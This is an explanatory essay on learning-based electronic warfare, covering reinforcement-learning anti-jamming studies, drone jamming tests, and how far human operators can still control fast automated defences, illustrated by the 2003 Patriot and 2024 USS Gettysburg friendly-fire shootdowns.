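Reinforcement learning can work without predicted success rates. The system acts, receives a score called the *reward*, which is higher for better results, and adjusts its later choices. The *state* is the information it has when it chooses, and an *action* is one of the responses available to it. This process produces a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each state.

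*How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to a simulated radio link. The reactive jammer listens and jams only when it detects a transmission. In the simplest version, the state is whether the jammer jammed the previous transmission, and the action is one of 101 power levels between 0 and 1. The reward is the capacity of the link, log₂(1 + ratio of signal to interference plus noise), so raising the power increases the reward until the jammer detects the transmission.

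The transmitter keeps a table with a score, Q(s,a), for each action a in each state s. After every transmission it corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the new score on the left and the old score on the right. The reward just received is r, the next state is s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest score in the table for any action a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old score. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the old score.

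Sagduyu and colleagues used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Suppose the transmitter was not jammed last time and now sends at power 0.3. The background noise is 0.1, so if the jammer does not hear the transmission the ratio is 3 and the reward is log₂(4) = 2. Let the old score be 20 and the best score in the next state 30 (both invented for the example). The new score is

20 + 0.1 × [2 + 0.95 × 30 − 20] = 21.05

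The score rises a little, and the transmitter becomes slightly more likely to choose this power. If the jammer had detected the transmission, the reward would have been close to 0 and, with a best next score of 18, this score would have dropped to about 19.7. Scores can be much larger than rewards because they include future rewards. For example, a steady reward of 2 per transmission gives a score of 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40.

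A transmitter that always took the highest-scoring action would never learn how well untried actions work. Sagduyu and colleagues therefore made it choose at random at first, then less and less often, down to 1% of the time. At their settings, this takes about 920,000 transmissions, in 4,600 rounds of 200. A radio can run that many experiments because most failures lose only a fraction of a second of data. An aircraft can't try random responses on a missile radar, so a policy for that job would have to learn mostly in simulators and on test ranges, with firm limits on what it may try in flight.

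Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments*, trained a radar to choose frequencies that avoid noise jamming. The radar earned 30 points when the jamming missed its signal entirely and lost 100 when the jamming covered it completely. In between, the score was the radar's measured ratio of signal to interference. The researchers chose the values 30 and −100, and different values could produce a more cautious or a bolder radar. If the score omits something, such as the noise a countermeasure causes on a friendly radio, training does not teach the radar to avoid it.

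### Learning to avoid a reactive jammer

The jammer that Sagduyu and colleagues simulated follows a simple rule. It raises its detection threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 after jamming a transmission, to save energy, and lowers it again after a slot in which it detects nothing. It also changes position every 5,000 rounds, so that the transmitter's signal reaches it at either half or full strength. The transmitter has no information about the thresholds or the jammer's position. The baseline is a transmitter that always uses full power.

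Over 20,000 rounds, the learner collected a total reward of 36,552 (about 1.8 per transmission), against 429 (about 0.02) for the baseline. Each time the jammer moved to where it could detect signals better, the learner's link was briefly jammed, then recovered within a few rounds as the learner lowered its power to just under the new limit.

The baseline makes the gain look larger than it is, because the jammer detects every transmission from a transmitter fixed at full power. By the paper's formulas, a fixed power of 0.19 would have stayed below the jammer's threshold in both positions and earned about 1.5 per transmission without learning. The learner earned roughly a fifth more. But an engineer could choose 0.19 only by knowing that threshold and how well the jammer could pick up the signal, which the learner had to find out.

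The other versions of the experiment have stronger baselines. When the transmitter could also change its modulation, the totals were 37,054 for learning and 12,060 for fixed settings. When it had a second channel to escape to, the totals were 43,737 and 22,195, with the fixed transmitter switching channels on a schedule. Sagduyu and colleagues then replaced the direct report of whether the jammer had struck with only the total power at the receiver, which a neural network used to choose what to do. This feedback was only mildly worse, and the reward fell mildly, by 3% on one channel and 10% on two.

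### Anti-jamming as online convex optimisation

Trial and error is slow when the system learns about only one action from each trial. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, looked for a way to learn more from each one. They simulated a radar that divides every pulse into four parts and sends each part on one of three frequencies, which gives 81 possible patterns. A jammer tries to match the frequencies and drowns out the echo of each part it matches.

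The radar's strategy is a list of 81 probabilities, one per pattern, from which it draws at random for each pulse. Each pattern has a cost between 0 and 1, depending on how far jamming pushes the echo's clarity below a useful level. The expected cost is the sum of the pattern costs weighted by their probabilities. This makes the problem convex, meaning that it has no false low points where a method that keeps moving downhill could get stuck. "Online" means that the radar updates the strategy after each pulse and cannot wait for a full set of data. The update is

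new weight of a pattern = old probability × e^(−η × cost)

where η sets the size of the step, and the radar then divides all the weights by their total so that they are probabilities again. With three equally likely patterns, costs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and η = 1, the probabilities go from a third each to about 51%, 31% and 19%.

The radar can directly measure only how well the pattern it sent performed. Exp3, a standard algorithm and one of the two baselines, uses only that measurement. Liu and colleagues also use information about the jammer. Their "action modelling" method identifies the jammer's frequencies from the received signal, then calculates how well each of the 81 patterns would have performed against them. Their "opponent modelling" method also counts how the jammer has responded to each recent sequence of moves, and uses the counts to predict its next move. The other baseline was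 a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. Sagduyu and colleagues used the same kind of learner for received power.

The measure was how many pulses each method needed before the radar consistently reached a ratio of 3 dB, averaged over 1,000 simulated trials. The radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, so each pulse counts as one millisecond.

| Jammer | Exp3 | Deep Q-network | Action modelling | Opponent modelling |
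|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the same mix of patterns throughout | 9,000 pulses (9 s) | 40,000 (40 s) | 1,500 (1.5 s) | 8 (0.008 s) |
| Follows a strict rule based on the last two pulses | Not reached | 200,000 (over 3 min) | Not reached | 1,200 (1.2 s) |
| Follows such a rule with an element of chance | Not reached | 1.2 million (20 min) | Not reached | 2,200 (2.2 s) |

Two seconds might be fast enough for a missile engagement, whereas twenty minutes is far too slow. The opponent-modelling method achieves this gain almost entirely by assuming that the jammer's rule never changes and depends on a short history of fixed length, and that the radar can tell what the jammer did in every round. The simulated jammers met all these conditions. If an enemy changed the rule every few seconds, the old counts would be misleading, and Liu and colleagues did not test that case.

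Sagduyu's transmitter and Liu's radar both protect their own signals, and both can measure how well this works. The radio's receiver reports what got through, and the radar measures interference in its own echo. The studies show that a machine with this kind of feedback can learn a useful response within an encounter, and that a good model of the opponent can cut the learning time several hundredfold. They do not show that a machine can learn to jam an enemy's radar, because the result of the jamming appears on a screen inside the enemy's vehicle, where the jammer cannot observe it.

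Research on learning to jam has often assumed that the jammer can tell how well its jamming works. *Jamming Bandits* (Amuru, Tekin and colleagues, 2014) proved that a jammer learning by trial against a fixed radio link will eventually find the best strategy, as judged by the errors it causes and the energy it uses. In *Linear Jamming Bandits* (2024), Schutz, Jakubisin and colleagues object that such studies often let the jammer observe those errors perfectly. They simulated a jammer with unreliable feedback, which they expected to slow its learning and make an effective strategy harder to find. Their jammer could still listen for acknowledgements, which many communications systems send when they receive a message but radars do not.

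### Inferring whether a countermeasure worked

A defender can judge a countermeasure by observing the hostile emitter's behaviour. The Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aimed to generate countermeasures against unknown radars during a mission and to evaluate them by how those radars were seen to respond. Haigh describes this evaluation as comparing expected effects with observed ones.

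In the 2024 patent, the system records the features of the radar's signal, including where the beam points, before it applies the countermeasure. It then watches for changes that seem to respond to the countermeasure. If nothing changes, there is no sign of an effect. If the signal keeps changing, the radar is probably trying one remedy after another without success. If the beam leaves the aircraft and goes back to sweeping, the radar may have lost its target. The system can also watch the weapon itself, since a missile that veers away is good evidence that the countermeasure worked. When a countermeasure fails these checks, the system can adjust its settings, try another one or keep the aircraft away from the radar. A related patent application, *Realtime Electronic Countermeasure Optimization*, describes this as a loop that starts with a verified library entry, chosen by a fixed rule, and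 varies its settings against the live radar until the effect is good enough.

These patents describe designs and are no evidence that the inference is reliable. A radar that stops tracking may have lost the aircraft, but its crew may also have handed the target to another radar, lost interest or switched to a heat-seeking missile that needs no radar. Suppose a countermeasure has an even chance of working, the radar returns to sweeping 80% of the time when it works, and it does so 30% of the time when it fails. The chance that the countermeasure worked, given that the radar went back to sweeping, is

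0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

The aircraft now has some evidence about whether the countermeasure is working, but probably not enough to justify a pilot flying closer. Observing for longer would help, but there is little time. The clearest evidence, a missile that misses, comes too late to affect the choice of countermeasure.

Uncertain feedback also slows learning, by an amount that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose one countermeasure works 60% of the time and another 40%, and the aircraft judges each outcome correctly with probability q. The difference it observes between them is

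observed difference = true difference × (2q − 1)

At q = 80%, the 20-point difference shrinks to 12 points. The number of trials needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to the inverse of its square, so the aircraft needs nearly three times as many. At q = 60% it needs 25 times as many, and at 50% the difference disappears, so no number of trials can detect it.

More trials cannot correct feedback that is wrong more often for one countermeasure than for another. Suppose the better countermeasure works 60% of the time and appears to work in a tenth of its failures. The worse one works 40% of the time, but in half its failures it causes a change in the radar's signal that looks like a lost target. The aircraft will record success rates of 64% for the better countermeasure and 70% for the worse one, and will favour the worse one more strongly the longer it learns.

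Using several countermeasures at once makes it even harder to tell which one worked. If the aircraft jams, drops chaff and turns sharply, and the radar loses track, nothing in the radar's signal shows which of them caused the loss. An engineer could have the system try one at a time to find out, but a crew with a missile in the air would not want it to hold back the others.

Some researchers try to infer more than success or failure. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) describes a way to test whether a radar's intercepted transmissions fit a consistent goal, and to estimate that goal. A defender who knew the radar's goal could better interpret a change in its behaviour. But a radar can also deliberately give false feedback, and *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022) calculates that a radar can badly distort such estimates with little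 loss in its own performance.

If an assessment is correct, it is useful beyond the aircraft that made it. The patent proposes recording in the shared library which countermeasures worked against a new radar and which old ones have stopped working. Reprogrammers on the ground would then receive a tested countermeasure along with the unfamiliar signal.

### Sharing detections and assigning responses

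A single receiver gets a good bearing to an emitter but usually a poor estimate of its distance. If two aircraft some way apart each take a bearing, the emitter lies near the point where the two lines cross. A one-degree error in a bearing shifts the line by about 900 metres at a range of 50 kilometres, so further bearings from other positions are useful.

The aircraft cannot send one another everything they receive. Haigh gives a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a minute as an example of the data such systems have to process, far more than a tactical radio link can carry. Each aircraft can instead send a short report with an emitter's measured features, its bearing, the time and a confidence level. Software then has to decide which reports describe the same emitter. If it gets this wrong, one radar appears twice on the shared map or two radars merge into one, much as can happen when sorting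 pulses.

With a common map, the network can divide up the work. Suppose two drones face two radars, with these illustrative chances of success:

| | Against radar 1 | Against radar 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 90% | 80% |
| Drone B | 70% | 20% |

If drones A and B each pick their own best target, both choose radar 1 and radar 2 keeps working. Assigning the strongest pairing first sends A against radar 1 and leaves B with radar 2, which it can hardly affect. This disrupts 1.1 radars on average. Sending A against radar 2 and B against radar 1 raises the average to 1.5, even though A no longer attacks its own best target. A program can check every combination of two drones and two radars, but with dozens of drones and radars that switch on and off, it has to recalculate constantly and may have to use a good assignment rather than the best one.

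One computer can make the assignment and send out orders, or every drone can run the same calculation on its own copy of the map. Separate calculations don't depend on a central computer, but they give the same result only while the copies match. A drone that misses an update may jam a radar that another drone is already jamming. Enemy jamming can also cut a drone off from the rest, so each drone needs a way to choose a response on its own.

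L3Harris, an American defence company, has built a network of this kind called Distributed Spectrum Collaboration and Operations, or DiSCO. In March L3Harris (2026) announced a simulation, with real equipment connected, in which DiSCO combined data from several drones into one picture of the spectrum. Hivemind, Shield AI's piloting program, used that picture to find safe areas and manoeuvre the drones. In April L3Harris (2026) reported a US Army experiment in which networked drones detected emitters, located them, combined the data and jammed them. The company calls this autonomous but does not say whether a person approved the jamming, so the experiment could have been operator-approved, operator-supervised or strictly autonomous.

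### The July 2026 flight test

The companies then tested DiSCO and Hivemind together in flight on a live range, according to a release published by both L3Harris (2026) and Shield AI (2026). The test used several drones carrying Deceptor, a small software-defined electronic warfare payload. One of the aircraft was a Green Wolf, an uncrewed vehicle that L3Harris makes for electronic attack and detection.

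The companies report that software carried out three steps with no human input. A drone detected unknown emitters and characterised their signals. It then shared the data through DiSCO. Hivemind, running on board the Green Wolf, used the data to reroute the drones that followed through a safe zone. Rerouting is a sensible response to automate early, because a needless detour uses fuel and time, while needless jamming can give away a drone's position or disrupt somebody else's signals.

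The release does not mention any aircraft jamming a target, although Green Wolf and Deceptor are designed for jamming. The Turkish business paper Ekonomim, in *L3Harris ve Shield AI güçlerini birleştirdi*, wrote that the system chose the most effective jamming technique and carried out an electronic attack without waiting for a command. The companies' account does not support this, and vendors seldom leave such a result out of a press release.

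The companies also do not describe any step in which the system did the harder work of choosing between countermeasures, judging whether one had worked or learning from the result. They do not give the number of emitters, the detection or false-alarm rate, or the reaction time. "Unknown" could mean a signal unlike anything in the library, or an ordinary radar whose location nobody had given the drones. The emitters were on a test range and, as far as the release shows, nobody was trying to deceive the aircraft.

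### How far fielded systems have gone

Systems that release countermeasures automatically under fixed rules have been in service for decades. One example is the ALE-47 decoy dispenser in its fully automatic mode. Systems that devise or learn a response during a mission have long been demonstrated, but there is much less public evidence of their use.

An aircraft was already jamming radios with the help of machine learning in 2016. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) describes flights by a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft, carrying learning software in a Raytheon electronic warfare system. According to Lockheed Martin's account, *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (I-Connect007), more than 25 people from government organisations watched the system sense, characterise and jam radios that adapted their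 signals. The targets were communications links, not radars. DARPA's *BLADE* page now lists the programme that produced the software as complete, but that does not show whether any military service adopted the result.

Work on radars followed a similar path. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare* (2016) describes the design for the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme as a closed loop of signal analysis, countermeasure and assessment, in which human operators could still give commands and receive feedback. BAE Systems later said that the technology had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment. Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* reports a further $13.3 million contract to prepare it for planned use on aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters.

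The 2026 tests added networking and, in the Army experiment, jamming by several drones together. L3Harris also describes Deceptor as suitable for thousands of uncrewed vehicles, but this claim about the design does not show that anyone has bought that many. In August the company showed the payload again at Project Convergence, an Army exercise in California. L3Harris (2026) listed it among its "key capabilities" there but did not mention autonomous operation.

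Such accounts don't show how much further secret programmes have gone. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of attacks on radars that use machine learning, uses simulated jamming because records of real engagements are classified. The public tests are consistent with Colonel Koslov's estimate in 2024 that equipment that makes its own decisions was a few years from reaching the front. They show software detecting, locating, sharing, rerouting and sometimes jamming, but none of the companies has published how often its system chose the right countermeasure or correctly judged that one had worked.

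## The speed of the cycle and what is left for the human operator

How much of the cycle a person can still control depends on how quickly the threat arrives. A ship or aircraft that first detects a missile at 25 km has about 83 seconds before impact if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, and about 28 seconds if it flies at 900 metres a second. Detection, identification, approval and the countermeasure's effect all have to fit into that time. Only approval needs a person, and it is usually the slowest of the four.

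### A time budget for one missile

Suppose the equipment needs 2 seconds to confirm that it has detected a missile and 1 second to identify it, and the countermeasure must begin 5 seconds before impact to have any effect. Together these use 8 seconds of the time before impact. The operator might need another 45 seconds to check the warning against outside information, for instance by calling a headquarters or looking up which friendly aircraft are due back; 10 seconds to approve a countermeasure from the display alone; or 5 seconds to notice that an automatic system is about to make a mistake and stop it. All these times are illustrative.

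| First detected at | Speed | Arrives after | Left for the operator | Outside check (45 s) | Approval from the display (10 s) | Stopping a mistake (5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | 75 s | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 25 km | 900 m/s | 28 s | 20 s | Too slow | Fits | Fits |
| 10 km | 900 m/s | 11 s | 3 s | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |

A slow missile leaves the operator time for a proper check. With a fast one, the operator can still approve the response, but must rely solely on the display, which shows the result of the machine's own analysis. A low-flying missile may stay behind a hill or below the horizon until it is 10 km away, and then only autonomous release is quick enough.

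The result in the middle row can easily change. If the signal is ambiguous and identification takes 15 seconds instead of 1, the operator has 6 seconds left, which is too little time to approve a response. Time can also run out when several missiles arrive at once, because one person approves responses one after another. At 10 seconds each, an operator could approve seven responses to slow missiles that arrive together, but only two to fast ones.

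Published figures for real crews fall in the same range. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that an American missile crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on what looked like an incoming missile. Crews in the Red Sea have seconds to decide whether to launch countermeasures against anti-ship missiles, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*.

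### Exchanges too fast to approve

Once jamming starts, the exchange between jammer and radar runs far faster than a missile's approach. Liu and colleagues' simulated radar chooses frequencies for 1,000 pulses a second. Even pressing a button when an expected light comes on takes a person roughly a quarter of a second, enough time for the radar to send 250 pulses. The radar learned to avoid a partly random jammer in 2.2 seconds. If a person had to approve every pulse, taking a quarter of a second each time, the same learning would take more than nine minutes.

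Jamming software might make 60,000 choices in a minute, too many for a person to approve one by one. An operator can still approve the start of the jamming and decide when it ends. A manufacturer could truthfully call such a system operator-approved even though no person chose any of the signals. The label therefore means little without a statement of what the approval covers.

So the operator's work moves earlier. Before the mission, or before entering a dangerous area, someone decides where the system may act, which types of emitter it may respond to, which frequencies it must leave alone, how much power it may use and for how long, and what it should do about a signal it labels "unknown". A crew that turns on automatic release only within range of a known missile battery already works this way. It decides while it has minutes to think, so the few seconds after a launch matter less.

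After that, the operator watches and, if necessary, stops the system. Nobody can follow thousands of pulses, so the display has to summarise them as symbols, status lights and perhaps a confidence level. Stopping the system helps with some mistakes much more than others. An operator who notices after five seconds that the jammer is drowning out a friendly radio can stop the jamming, but cannot call back a flare that has already left the aircraft.

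### Watching a machine that is usually right

People are not very good at this kind of watching. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War because radar operators on long patrols were missing signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had volunteers watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a rare double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

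Besides boring operators, reliable automation leads them to trust it too much. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simulated flying task to do by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People noticed 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when its reliability kept changing. People who had nothing to do except monitor the gauges caught nearly all the failures. A fighter pilot is much closer to the constant-reliability group, with an aircraft to fly and a system that has behaved the same way on every previous sortie.

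*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who monitored instruments with and without a computer aid. The aid was nearly always right. When it missed an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Many also followed the aid when it was wrong, even though their instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

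None of these volunteers was a trained crew under fire, so the percentages don't transfer directly. But they suggest that supervisors may become less attentive as a system improves, which offsets part of the gain. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 10% of cases and its supervisor, who has learned to be wary, catches 80% of them. Mistakes get through in 2% of cases. Engineers then improve the system until it errs in only 1% of cases, and the supervisor relaxes and catches a third of those mistakes. Now about 0.67% of cases have a mistake that gets through. A tenfold reduction in the system's errors has reduced the errors that get through only threefold. An air force may reasonably accept a less attentive supervisor because the overall result is still better, but it should not count on the supervisor's earlier performance when it estimates the risk.

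Skill fades more slowly, and it fades unevenly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. Electronic defence relies heavily on cognitive skills like these. An operator who has only ever read a classifier's answers has less experience to draw on when questioning them than one who used to identify radars from lookup tables.

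### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Automated air defence is the best-documented case of people supervising such machines in war. It is an imperfect comparison for jamming because it fires missiles, and a mistaken launch can kill within a minute. A mistaken jamming signal seldom kills anyone directly, and a crew can switch it off. But operators of both systems have very little time to judge whether to believe the software's label for a signal.

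Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Patriot is a ground-based system for destroying aircraft and missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, its computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.

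The computer based that label on the jet's flight path and its failure to answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The computer applied its criteria as people had programmed them, but the criteria were poor. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

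The battery's crew decided to fire. They had about a minute, and the board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board used "autonomous" to describe the battery's isolation from other units, not a launch without operator approval.

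*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery: its criteria, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. The British list seems more useful to a designer, because transponders will keep failing and a defence has to cope when they do.

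On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew his F/A-18C back to his carrier. Two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft or which procedures the soldiers broke, so it is hard to tell how much of the error was the machine's and how much was theirs. A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

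The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success over the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two friendly aircraft shot down were a tiny share of those sorties, about one in 20,000, but a much larger number relative to the nine missiles engaged.

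The board judged that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that crews' trust in the software suited a system designed for heavy missile attacks. But over Iraq in 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, and neither the software nor the training had allowed for such a low base rate of missiles. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

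### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Two decades later, a US Navy crew made a similar mistake despite having much more information. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of a carrier group in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, after an attack by Houthi drones and missiles, it fired two missiles about a minute apart at two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed a jet whose crew had ejected just in time. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

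Several of the systems the crew relied on had not worked properly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length, describes intermittent IFF failures and repeated losses of Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land. Navy officials said that the IFF problem was a software fault that also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

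The equipment showed the jets as "unknown", and it was people in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs a battle, who took them for anti-ship missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on board thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch was changing over as the jets came back, and the ship had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. It had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The captain then decided to shoot, a decision that investigators called "neither reasonable nor prudent".

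They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF had failed, which made a missing reply weaker evidence that a track was hostile. Suppose there are ten friendly tracks for every hostile one, and hostile tracks never reply. If IFF gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft, a silent track is hostile about 91% of the time. If a fault cuts replies to 50%, the figure drops to 17%. A silent track looks the same on the screen in both cases, so an operator has to know the state of the equipment to tell them apart. An automatic system that uses silence as evidence needs the same information.

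More time might not have saved the first jet. Investigators found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but failed to speak up firmly, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. After the first missile, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," but the officer supervising the battle from the carrier gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile came a minute after the first, so that supervision was far too slow to affect it. Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second missile.

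Accounts differ on how far the equipment or the crew was to blame. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, weak backup and lack of cohesion, but no equipment faults. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, then describes IFF and radar malfunctions a few paragraphs later. The passages that TWZ quotes support a joint explanation, in which faulty equipment removed the friendly label and people then applied a hostile one.

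In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, the retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer writes that an operator on the Gettysburg correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions. The operator apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the ship's computer. The account is unconfirmed, since Eyer relied on unnamed informants and wrote before the Navy released its findings, and the Navy's summary does not mention the episode. If he is right, the operator's correct identification did not reach the captain because of the ship's software.

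### People also misidentify aircraft

Giving people more control is not always the remedy in such cases, because people make the same mistakes with less automation. On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew ejected and survived.

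The official statement did not specify the type of air defence involved. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and no longer favoured the theory of a ground-launched missile. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot should first interrogate the other aircraft by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, identify it by sight. He found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft.

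If the early reports are right, a pilot misidentified three F-15Es in one encounter, on a morning when Iranian drones and missiles were attacking the region. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on or what the suspected pilot's displays showed, so equipment may have played a part here too. Still, the case shows that removing an automatic classifier would not eliminate fear, haste or the expectation of an attack.

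Besides the two aircraft that Patriot missiles shot down in the 2003 campaign, the Defense Science Board counted a US aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery because its crew mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Comparing people and machines fairly would require their error rates on the same tracks under the same pressure. Accident reports are not enough to calculate these rates, because no one investigates when a crew holds fire and a friendly aircraft lands safely.

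### Whether limits set in advance are real control

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that human supervision of automated air defence systems has often become nominal. They catalogued automated features in 28 such systems and closely examined four that had mistakenly shot down civilian or military aircraft. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up with a role that was "minimal but impossibly complex". The operator has little to do for hours and must then understand, within seconds, a situation that the machine has been handling.

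They set three conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's conclusion. The operator should also be able to abort the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could abort but fell short on all three conditions. The crew had little training in false alarms and a limited view of the airspace, and the Army had taught them to trust the machine.

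The Gettysburg case fits Bode and Watts's argument less well. The crew had people, radios and enough information to question the label, but nobody questioned it effectively. Bode and Watts accept that training is necessary but will not solve everything. Their choice of cases also limits their findings, because studying four systems with known disasters cannot show how many disasters supervisors prevented. They want international law to require meaningful human control at the moment a weapon is used, but their evidence about failures is not enough by itself to establish the need for that rule.

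Wood (2026), by contrast, argues that people can control a system through limits they set before using it, even if nobody can watch or stop it afterwards. For example, someone who sets an office thermostat to 72 °F controls the temperature without approving each burst of heat. Wood extends this to a thermostat that learns from sensors how warm its owner feels. If the owner wears a thick sweater and the thermostat cools the room, harming a sick visitor, Wood still considers the thermostat under the control of the owner, who failed to think of the visitor.

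Both sides accept that having a button to press may not give a person any control, but they disagree about whether control requires a chance to correct the particular case. Bode and Watts argue that the person needs to understand the specific attack and its target, and be able to refuse it. Wood argues that it is enough for the person to choose the limits and for the machine to carry out that person's will within them. He assumes that the people deploying the system are trying to obey the law, and he connects control with legal responsibility.

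An obvious objection to the thermostat comparison is that an office is predictable and has no enemy in it. The Patriot also worked within limits that people had set in advance, and it classified a Tornado as a missile. Wood could fairly answer that those were bad limits and that the inquiries proposed better ones. The British board wanted criteria that fitted Iraqi weapons. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control and also safe corridors for returning aircraft, which protect a friendly jet even if the operator is tired or trusts the screen too much.

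Such a limit protects the jet only while everybody knows where the corridor is. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, an early Houthi response led commanders to give returning strike aircraft new defensive tasks, and the cruiser's captain said he was surprised. Limits based on the original plan would have been out of date within hours. Somebody has to notice such changes and adjust the limits. This is also supervision, but a person can manage it because it happens over minutes or hours.

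For jamming, the time budget settles part of the dispute, because no one can refuse one pulse among a thousand a second. Advance limits are the only control available at that level, and engineering and testing must ensure that they hold in practice. A person can still meet Bode and Watts's conditions when setting the limits and switching the system on, by knowing which radars the classifier confuses, which friendly and civilian emitters are nearby, and how common hostile signals are likely to be. A crew returning from enemy territory to busy friendly airspace needs to change the settings on the way.

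## How an adversary can attack a defence that decides for itself

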